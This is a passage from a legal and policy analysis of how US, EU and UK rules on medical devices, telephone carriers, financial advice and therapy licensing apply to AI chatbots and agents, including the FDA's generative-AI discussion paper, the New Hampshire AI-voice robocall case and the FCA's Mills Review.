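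The wellness guidance came out two months later and did not contain the framework the experts had asked for. The FDA has since listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing. It has also started a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies can collect real-world data without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

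These steps mainly affect companies that say they offer treatment. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health. That would mean basing oversight on what people use a product for instead of on the maker's stated purpose.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

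By autumn 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Generative AI is hard to authorise partly because nobody can test every question a user might ask, and partly because authorisation applies to the version the agency reviewed. The maker of a fixed device tests the design and retests it after changing it. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a generative model may change continuously, or its performance may drift without any distinct modification, in which case nothing triggers a new test.

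The FDA's main response to software that changes is the predetermined change control plan. In its application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. For example, a company whose software finds fractures in X-rays could plan to retrain it every year on images from more hospitals, and release the new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one on a fixed set of test images. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

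These plans suit a narrow model that the device maker trains itself. They work less well for a company that rents a general model from a large developer, because the company can't describe in advance what the developer will change. One update might alter the model's medical knowledge, its tone and how readily it answers.

On August 18, the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Under its approach, the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, including the parts that depend on someone else's model. The agency asks whether contracts and technical controls could help the maker detect updates to that model. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information in a "master file", which device makers could cite in their applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison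 Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA the capsule's ingredients without telling the drug company.

A master file would help the regulator more than the device maker, who would still be responsible for a component it could not inspect. Because filing would be voluntary, a developer with little interest in the medical market might not file one.

The paper also borrows from how doctors qualify. A product would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety, and its maker would then confirm the results on real patients' data or in a trial. The amount of evidence the FDA required would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's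 duties.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before, for other devices, but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Covington notes that the key guidance took years to arrive after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019. It adds that the new paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices, which is what the makers of general-purpose chatbots most need to know.

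### Intended purpose in the EU and the UK

European law also starts from the maker's purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product's intended purpose is the use the manufacturer states in its label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 take a similar approach. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that equipment for recording brain activity was not a medical device if its maker had not intended it for medical use. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can rely on the same reasoning if it claims no medical purpose for the product.

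The EU has no equivalent of the four US criteria. In *Snitem v Philips France* (2017), the Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug interaction alerts among the functions that are not devices. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* reports that the EU puts decision support software in at least a moderate risk class. It adds that chatbots claiming to give patients medical advice are probably on the EU market illegally, despite the EU's stricter definition.

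Updates raise much the same problem in Europe and the United States. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes how the EU and UK systems expect a maker to assess the risks of a change and validate it before release, and compares this to the FDA's change control plans.

### The case for the American exclusions

The exclusions are deliberate, and there are good reasons for them. Software that matches a patient to a clinical guideline does roughly what a textbook or a well-read colleague does, and neither needs approval. The FDA's examples of excluded functions include warning a doctor that a patient with asthma should not have certain beta-blockers, flagging a duplicate test and giving reminders about cancer screening. Delaying such tools for review could harm patients. A clinician who uses them still makes the decision and answers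 for it under licensing and malpractice law.

The four criteria largely follow this reasoning, since software loses the exclusion when a clinician can no longer check it. Some critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), urged the agency to exclude software that falls outside the statutory definition of a device from its plans for generative AI.

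The weak point is the assumption that clinicians will check the software's recommendations. The FDA's decision support guidance describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. A doctor who can review the basis for every recommendation may stop doing so after the first few hundred turn out to be right.

Congress excluded software that advises health professionals from device law. That exclusion does not cover general-purpose chatbots that answer patients directly, such as a man asking about his chest pain. These chatbots are still outside device law because their makers claim no medical purpose and the FDA has not challenged that position.

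Leaving such chatbots alone needs a separate justification. People have long been free to look up their symptoms in books and on search engines, and a law covering every product that discusses illness would cover those too. Companies might also respond to such a law by making their chatbots refuse health questions, which would be hardest on people who can't easily see a doctor. These reasons are persuasive for a chatbot that answers an occasional question about a rash, but much less so for a service that invites users to connect their medical records.

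## Telecom carrier: calls made with AI voices and proposals to treat AI firms as carriers

American telephone law depends on what a firm does with other people's messages, particularly whether it passes them on unchanged. Regulators have applied this law to callers who use AI voices, and some scholars would extend part of it to AI companies.

### Carriers and information services

A common carrier offers to carry goods, people or messages for anyone who pays, and does not choose what its customers send. Courts imposed special duties on ferry and stagecoach operators long before telephones existed. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a telephone company must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, charge reasonable rates and not discriminate unreasonably between customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces these duties.

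Since 1996 the Act has distinguished telecommunications from information services. Telecommunications means sending information of the user's choosing to points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". An information service offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming" or otherwise handling information through telecommunications. A firm is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications.

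Suppose a woman calls an AI assistant to ask about train times. The phone company carries her voice unchanged, so it is acting as a carrier. The assistant generates a reply, so it seems to be providing an information service. The FCC has much less power over information services than over carriers.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although they could vote in both.

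The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) traces the call to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who wrote the script, including Biden's favourite word, "malarkey". A street magician he knew made the recording for $150, using voice software from ElevenLabs. For the caller ID, Kramer picked a number belonging to the household of a former state party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Fortune (2024) names her as Kathy Sullivan. Kramer told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number.

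Voice Broadcasting, an automated-calling company, then made 9,581 calls using equipment belonging to an affiliate, Life Corp. Lingo Telecom was the first phone company to carry some of these calls. The message told people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted the calls to stop, and she had to leave a dinner to deal with the replies.

### AI voices as "artificial" voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled that these words cover current AI technologies that generate human voices. Telemarketers generally need the recipient's written consent before calling with such a voice. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) adds that the rules apply even if a live agent on the line controls the voice.

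Under the FCC's ruling, calls with AI voices are subject to the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded calls, and are legal if the caller complies with them. The FCC's press release (2024) said the ruling made AI voices in robocalls "illegal", but the law firm Wiley points out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that this is too strong.

The ruling made little difference to calls like Kramer's, because a recorded message was already "prerecorded" whether the voice was a person's or an AI's. It matters more for a system that composes its side of a live conversation. Nobody has recorded those sentences beforehand, so the 1991 Act's voice restrictions apply only if the voice is "artificial".

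In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing private suits under the 1991 Act need not follow the FCC's interpretation of it. Most judges would probably still agree with the FCC, because "artificial voice" naturally describes a cloned voice.

### Penalties for the caller and the carrier

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under another statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids knowingly transmitting misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was intentional, harmful and egregious. Kramer never contested the proposed fine.

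A breach of the 2009 Act does not depend on the call's content, although the FCC treated the cloned voice as further evidence of Kramer's intent. If he had used the same voice but displayed his own number, the FCC could not have imposed this fine.

New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him in June 2025. His lawyer had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate. Kramer still faced the fine and civil damages, according to Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*.

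The FCC's complaint against Lingo concerned verification. Lingo said that it had not been "involved whatsoever in the production of these calls", which would be a good answer to a claim about their content but did not address this complaint. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the first carrier attaches a digital signature to a call showing how far it can vouch for the caller ID. The highest level of attestation means that the carrier knows the customer and has established the customer's right to use the number. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024) reports that the FCC proposed a $2 million fine because Lingo had passed on calls without appropriate attestation. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024 and agreed to find out more about its customers and the companies that send it calls, and to follow strict authentication procedures.

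A carrier can meet this duty without listening to calls or recognising cloned voices, because it only has to check who the customer is and which numbers the customer may use. These checks would also catch someone who used a human impersonator with a false number.

| Participant | Part in the calls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script, chose the voters and the false number | $6 million fine; civil damages; acquitted of state crimes |
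| The magician | Made the recording | No FCC fine |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the voice software | No FCC fine |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corp. | Placed the calls | State officials ordered Life to stop |
| Lingo Telecom | Put calls on the phone network | $1 million settlement and verification duties |

### The maker of the voice

The FCC's order mentions ElevenLabs only to explain how the magician made the recording. According to the FCC's draft order *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the 1991 Act puts the duty to get consent on "any person making robocalls". Someone who does not physically place a call can still count as its maker if they are closely enough involved, which the FCC judges from all the circumstances. Kramer easily met that test, but a software company that generates an audio file without knowing who will receive the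 call or what number it will come from almost certainly does not.

ElevenLabs therefore had no duty under either telephone statute to check that Biden had consented to the use of his voice, though it was better placed than Lingo to do so. It could have required proof of consent before cloning a voice, or blocked the voices of well-known politicians. Such checks would catch some abuses, but they would also make work harder for some satirists and would not stop a caller who used a freely available model on his own computer.

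Some laws now apply to the tool itself. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, makes a company liable for supplying software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A company that makes a general voice generator with many lawful uses can argue that this is not its primary purpose. In the EU, the AI Act's transparency rules require providers of voice generators to mark their output as artificial. The mark may help a platform detect a fake, but if only software can read it, a voter on the telephone won't notice it.

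In 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to disclose at the start of a call that they are using an AI voice. That duty would again fall on the caller, and someone in Kramer's position would ignore it.

### A request to loosen the rule

Under the 1991 Act, political groups can make unsolicited automated calls to landlines but generally need consent for such calls to mobile phones. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let callers use artificial voices, including AI voices, for noncommercial political calls to mobiles without consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) opened the request to public comment that September.

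Callers would have to let people opt out and could make no more than three calls to each person in 30 days. The group's president, David McIntosh, argued that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as a delivery update, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The comparison has some force because the FCC exempts some useful messages from the consent rule. But people expect a delivery update because they ordered something, and they may have had no contact with the political group that calls them.

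Swenson reports that the waiver would also cover live conversations run by language models. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that such a system could make false promises about a candidate or give voters incomplete information. Other laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would remain in force, but Kramer's acquittal suggests that they can be hard to enforce. A consent rule is simple to apply because nobody has to prove what the caller intended. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the request as pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

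### The FCC and state AI laws

The White House has also tried to give the FCC a role in regulating AI developers. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told the agency to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. FedScoop reported that Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, later told Congress, "We're going to initiate a proceeding", and said he was open-minded about the result.

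It is unclear whether the FCC has since opened that proceeding, and it does not appear to have adopted a standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has gone further with its part of the order. The FTC says it proposed a policy statement on state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and took comments until 31 July 2026.

Before the order, the FCC had asked whether it should override state AI regulations, as part of an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. The relevant power is section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it set aside state rules that prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect. The best argument for using this power is that phone companies run their networks partly with AI. If a state banned the software a carrier needed to route calls, section 253 might well apply.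 But that argument would not apply to a state law requiring a chatbot developer to publish its safety tests.

In comments published by the California Attorney General, 23 state attorneys general told the FCC that AI is an information service and therefore outside section 253. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reports their argument that the FCC's reading would extend the agency's power to "the entire economy", including driverless cars and the work of lawyers. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, likewise argued that Congress had not given the FCC jurisdiction to override state AI laws.

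The attorneys general have the stronger argument, and an earlier FCC defeat supports it. After classifying broadband as an information service, the agency tried to stop states from passing their own net neutrality rules, which prevent internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not forbid state rules in an area where it had given up its own power to regulate, unless Congress had separately authorised it to. A president cannot supply that authority by executive order.

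The FCC could try to bring AI within section 253 by classifying it as telecommunications. But that would make AI companies common carriers, with duties to serve the public and charge reasonable rates. Few of them would want to take on those duties to avoid some state paperwork.

### The argument for treating AI firms as carriers

Some people want powerful technology companies to have duties like those of carriers. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2021 that some digital platforms resemble common carriers closely enough for legislatures to regulate them similarly. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply the law of networks and utilities to AI, including its rules against discrimination between customers.

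The argument for treating AI firms as carriers usually begins with market power. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few firms can do it, and a business that one of them refuses to serve may have no comparable alternative. This was truer of the old telephone monopoly than of chatbots, since several companies sell similar chatbots and anyone can download an open model. The premise is stronger for the chips and cloud computing that AI developers have to buy. Common carriage doesn't require market power, though, since taxis and airlines can be common carriers in competitive markets.

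Another argument for treating AI firms as carriers is public dependence. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let a state cap the prices of grain warehouses because so much of the public's trade had to pass through them. If people come to need AI to work or to deal with their government, losing access could seriously harm them. That is a good reason for some kind of regulation, but not for carrier rules in particular. People also depend on doctors, and the law regulates them through licences and malpractice claims.

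Carrier status assumes that a company conveys other people's words neutrally, which a chatbot company does not do. Suppose a tenant wants to know how to make his landlord repair the boiler. If he telephones a friend, the phone company delivers his words unchanged and has no part in the friend's advice. If he asks a chatbot, no other person is involved, and the company's own model composes the advice, perhaps several hundred words that he did not choose. Because its model writes the advice, the company also has a weaker claim to immunity as a host, and it would be odd to let it escape responsibility for the advice by calling it a carrier.

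Supporters can point out that a legislature may, within limits, impose carriage duties on a business that doesn't fit the old definition. Texas barred large social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and a federal appeals judge defended the law partly on common carrier grounds. The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), reasoning that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A company that trains a model to answer in a particular way has at least as good a claim to be making choices about speech.

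### Whether carriers could refuse dangerous requests

AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. A duty to serve everyone would not by itself forbid these refusals, because a company that refuses the same request from every customer does not discriminate between customers and can still answer their other questions.

The carrier's duty not to choose content is a bigger problem. Two people may discuss a dangerous pathogen on the telephone, using details from published papers, and the phone company should not cut them off because it dislikes the subject. If the same rule applied to a model, its developer might have to supply those details unless the law forbade it. The developer would also have to justify suspending a user for suspicious but lawful questions.

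Supporters reply that carriers have never had to accept everything. Railways could turn away dangerous goods, and the Communications Act forbids only unreasonable discrimination. More recently, in the New Hampshire case, the FCC gave Lingo 48 hours in February 2024 to deal with its illegal robocalls, and told other phone companies that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if it failed.

That example helps them less than it seems to, because the phone companies would have had a regulator's permission to block a carrier that passed on illegal calls, whereas a developer often has to decide by itself whether a lawful request is too dangerous to answer. Under a carriage rule, a regulator or court could overrule the developer's decision. A statute could avoid this by presuming that refusals on published safety grounds are reasonable. Most safety refusals would then stand, but developers would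 also keep most of their control over content.

The case for treating AI firms as carriers is stronger for access to a model than for what the model says. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the direct access of Windsurf, a coding company, to its Claude models at a few days' notice, while OpenAI was reportedly preparing to buy Windsurf. Anthropic said it wanted to reserve its limited computing capacity for lasting partners. A rule against unreasonable discrimination would have required Anthropic to show that this was a fair way to ration capacity. Claude could still have refused dangerous requests from any user, including Windsurf's.

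## Financial adviser: advice from systems that hold no licence

A financial adviser is responsible for every recommendation they make, unlike a phone company, which is not responsible for the advice its customers give each other. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) traces financial regulation to the duty of care a licensed adviser owes a client. Many people now ask chatbots their financial questions. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that around 26% of British consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Whether the companies behind these tools have an adviser's duties depends on what the law counts as advice.

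### The American definition of an adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. Securities include shares, bonds and funds but not ordinary savings accounts, so the Act does not cover a tool that only helps people budget or find a better interest rate.

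The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) read the rest of the definition broadly in a 1987 release. Compensation can be any economic benefit, including part of a larger fee. Someone who recommends particular securities is in the business of advising unless they do so only in rare, isolated instances.

Large advisers must register with the SEC, and smaller ones generally register with a state. A registered adviser has to publish its fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, keep records and run a compliance programme. Above all, it owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which the Supreme Court recognised in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The adviser must find out enough about a client's circumstances to give suitable advice, and must not put its own interests first. The SEC handles most enforcement. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979),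 the Court held that a client can sue under the Investment Advisers Act to cancel the contract and recover fees, but not investment losses.

### *Lowe v. SEC* and the publisher's exclusion

Congress excluded the publishers of "bona fide" newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". This exclusion was at issue in the SEC's case against Christopher Lowe. His firm was a registered adviser until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept selling newsletters that recommended stocks, and the SEC sued to stop him.

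In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. Justice Stevens's majority opinion held that the newsletters came within the exclusion because every subscriber received the same impersonal advice, the commentary was disinterested and did not promote stocks for a hidden interest, and Lowe did not time the newsletters to particular market events. Three other justices thought that Lowe was an adviser, but that the First Amendment did not let the government stop him from publishing.

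The exclusion gives different results for three products that a teacher with $60,000 to invest might use. The first is a monthly newsletter that recommends ten funds. It is excluded even if all ten are wrong for her, because the writer knows nothing about her.

The second is a robo-adviser, an online service that asks about her age, income, goals and tolerance for losses, then builds and manages a portfolio for a yearly fee. Its advice is personal, so its operator is an investment adviser. SEC staff guidance from 2017 treats robo-advisers as subject to the Act's fiduciary duty like any other registered adviser, so automating the advice doesn't exempt a company from the Act.

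The third is a general-purpose chatbot that costs her $20 a month. She has pasted in her account statements, and it has stored her goal of retiring at 60. When she asks what to do, it recommends selling half of her shares in one company and buying a named index fund. The publisher's exclusion should not protect this answer, because the chatbot generated it for her alone and based it on her finances.

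The chatbot's maker would have to argue that it never met the basic definition, because it sells a general assistant and is not in the business of advising on securities. That argument is weak under the SEC staff's 1987 interpretation, since her subscription is an economic benefit and a popular chatbot probably recommends particular securities many times a day. But the staff were writing about financial planners and pension consultants, and their interpretation does not bind a court. The maker of a free chatbot could argue more strongly that it receives no compensation.

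The SEC does not appear to have treated any general-purpose chatbot as an adviser. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University School of Law, called the question of who is responsible for a chatbot's advice "really unresolved", according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*.

If the SEC acted, it would raise the free speech question that Stevens avoided. Justice White, who wrote for the three concurring justices, would have let the government require a licence from someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment on the client's behalf. The teacher's chatbot comes close to doing this. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court declined to recognise professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, so White's distinction is less secure than it was.

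### The SEC's predictive analytics proposal

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. Suppose, for example, that the company behind a trading app earns money on every trade, and its software learns that customers trade more after a cheerful notification late in the evening. The software will then send more of these notifications, whether or not the trades are good for the customers.

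Under the proposal, the company would have had to look for such conflicts and eliminate or neutralise any that put its interests ahead of its customers'. Disclosing such a conflict would not have been enough. The rule would have covered any algorithm, model or similar process that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Critics said this could include a spreadsheet, and two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal.

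The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others, and said it would publish a new one if it returned to the subject. It does not appear to have done so. Advisers remain subject to their fiduciary duty, and brokers to Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 rule that requires them to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a security. The SEC can also use the general ban on misleading clients. In March 2024 two advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they made false claims about their use of AI.

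The withdrawn rule would have done little to protect the teacher, because it applied only to brokers and investment advisers. A chatbot company that was neither could have designed its product to keep her trading without breaking the rule.

### Advice, guidance and targeted support in Britain

In Britain, advising on investments is a regulated financial activity. Anyone who carries on such an activity "by way of business" without authorisation from the FCA commits a crime. Mills describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on the individual's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows down the options without recommending one to that person.

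A retired man has £90,000 in his pension and withdraws £9,000 a year. A guidance service can tell him that withdrawals of this size may exhaust a pension in little more than a decade, and explain the alternatives. A regulated adviser can study his health, debts and other income, then tell him to withdraw £4,500 a year and move his money into a particular fund. If that advice is unsuitable, he can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and a compensation scheme may pay him if the adviser's firm has failed.

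Such advice is expensive, and only about 9% of consumers receive it. Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to get permission to offer something in between, called targeted support. A firm defines a group of customers with common characteristics, such as people drawing down their pensions unusually fast, and makes a recommendation designed for that group. The firm could tell the man that people in his position should consider withdrawing less, but it would not tailor a figure to his health and debts.

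A chatbot will readily give him that figure. Mills reports that regulated firms complain they are not allowed to offer support as personal as an unregulated AI platform can. This is an unusually sharp case of functional equivalence, because an unlicensed company can do something for the man that a licensed company with permission only for targeted support cannot.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. He received 140 written submissions and published his review in July 2026. Much of the review relies on a five-level scale of the human's role as AI takes on more of the work. Mills judges how well each part of British financial regulation works at each level. His results for the regulatory perimeter and for the boundary between advice and guidance follow.

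| Human's role | Example of what the AI does | Regulatory perimeter | Advice boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Summarises a product's terms | Works | Works |
| 2. Collaborator | Compares savings products with the user | Increasing complexity | Works |
| 3. Consultant | Builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Emerging pressure | Increasing complexity |
| 4. Approver | Prepares a transfer for the user to approve | Pressure | Pressure |
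| 5. Observer | Carries out approved actions and logs them for review | Possible mismatch with the framework | Possible regulatory arbitrage |

The perimeter comes under strain at level 3, when the AI recommends and the human still decides. The rules for licensed firms last longer. Mills expects two of them to come under strain only at level 5: the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They last longer because they apply to firms that the FCA already regulates, whereas the perimeter has to determine whether there is such a firm at all.

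Elsewhere in the review, Mills concludes that existing regulatory tools work effectively at the first three levels. That is true of the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, but by his own assessment it is not true of the perimeter. His ratings are judgments about what may happen and are not based on measurements of harm. However, the retired man's chatbot has already reached level 3 by recommending a rate of withdrawal.

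Mills nevertheless thinks the activity-based perimeter remains broadly sound. He worries that a general-purpose tool may shape a person's decision without clearly doing any of the listed activities. He has not seen technology firms trying to make finance a core business, but he expects them to introduce referral fees and paid placement. He thinks services much like regulated ones could become established outside the perimeter before regulators adapt.

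His first recommendation is therefore a review of general-purpose models, to be finished within three to six months. It would examine how people use these models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, how the advice boundary works in a conversation, and when a general-purpose tool acts "by way of business". The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the regulatory perimeter, or leave both as they are.

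In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to consider asking for new powers, such as a stronger role in the Designated Activities Regime. This regime lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring a firm to obtain full authorisation. That could suit a chatbot company, which might have to meet a few rules on financial answers without becoming a licensed adviser in everything it does.

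There is a good argument for regulating this advice cautiously. Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, and a chatbot that persuades people to move their money could do them a lot of good. As with health questions, a strict rule could lead companies to make their chatbots refuse to answer, and most of the people who lost this help could not afford an adviser.

### What the FCA has done since

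The FCA has chosen to explain the boundary of regulation without changing it. In August 2026 it reaffirmed that general-purpose chatbots are unregulated and that tools set up specifically to give financial advice would probably need authorisation, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. In an accompanying survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and almost a third expected the ombudsman or the compensation scheme to cover them if the advice went badly.

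On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech called *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) quotes her as saying, "Our answer is not simply to expand our remit". She wanted to make the existing boundary clear. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that she also asked the makers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers, and that the FCA was taking up six of Mills's seven recommendations in its current work. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out campaigning for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The new powers Mills had in mind therefore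 look unlikely for now.

Disclaimers can correct a false belief about compensation, but they don't give the user anyone to complain to, and they may not change behaviour much. In the August survey, 73% accepted that AI can give inaccurate information, yet 38% were happy to invest on the basis of AI output alone, so some respondents must have been in both groups.

In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The companies behind these agents have to work out which of these activities need authorisation. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and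 financial advice among the activities that may need it.

Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament sets the regulatory perimeter. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that an app that starts by presenting information may come within that perimeter as its maker adds functions, so one assessment at launch isn't enough.

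Licensed firms remain fully responsible for AI they buy from others. The FCA has published examples of good and poor controls. Firms must also prepare for customers' agents. A bank has to decide, for instance, whether to accept a payment an agent has ordered, how to check the agent's authority and who bears the loss if the agent was mistaken. The FCA's advice to consumers describes two ways of giving an agent authority. The customer can approve each transaction or set limits within which the agent may act. These correspond roughly to levels 4 and 5 on Mills's scale.

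The November expectations are therefore clearest about software that acts. At level 3, where Mills found the first real pressure on the regulatory perimeter, a general-purpose chatbot that only recommends still faces nothing firmer than a request for disclaimers. The FCA plans a "policy sprint" on agents with companies and policymakers, but had set no date for it when it announced the expectations. It does not appear to have published the review of general-purpose models that Mills wanted by early January 2027.

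### Gareth Fatchett's objection

The FCA's published position is that users of general-purpose models do not receive regulated financial advice. Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), arguing that the conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". He tested it by asking several widely available models for financial advice. He accepts that there are "genuine legal complications".

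The wording of the law gives his doubts some support. Since 2018, only a personal recommendation has counted as regulated investment advice for most authorised firms. An older, wider definition still applies to unauthorised companies and covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. If a chatbot tells the retired man to move his pension into a named fund because it suits his plans, the answer seems to meet both definitions. Neither depends on whether the company intended to build an adviser. The FCA's distinction between general-purpose tools and those "specifically set up" for advice looks more like the intended-use test in medical device law than a rule about activities.

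The FCA's position has some legal support too. The rules apply only if the company is advising by way of business, and it could say that its business is supplying software. British law also has a publisher's exclusion, which covers periodicals and regularly updated information services if their principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to buy or sell investments. This exclusion looks at the purpose of the whole service, whereas the US Supreme Court in *Lowe* asked whether the advice was impersonal. The British test helps a chatbot used mostly for other things, but it is much less certain that a private answer about one man's pension is part of the kind of information service the drafters had in mind.

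The breach is therefore not "obvious", but the FCA's general statement is too strong for a chatbot that knows the user's finances and names a fund. According to Albu, the FCA acknowledged in its November expectations that these questions can be complex when a language model relies on personalised context.

### Illinois and AI therapy

Therapy is another licensed profession whose work chatbots can imitate. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, expressly including therapy through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

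The Act binds companies as well as therapists. A start-up can't sell an "AI therapist" in Illinois, even if it warns customers that no human is involved. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the client's written consent, to record or transcribe sessions. But the therapist may not let AI communicate with clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions, and must review any treatment plan it drafts.

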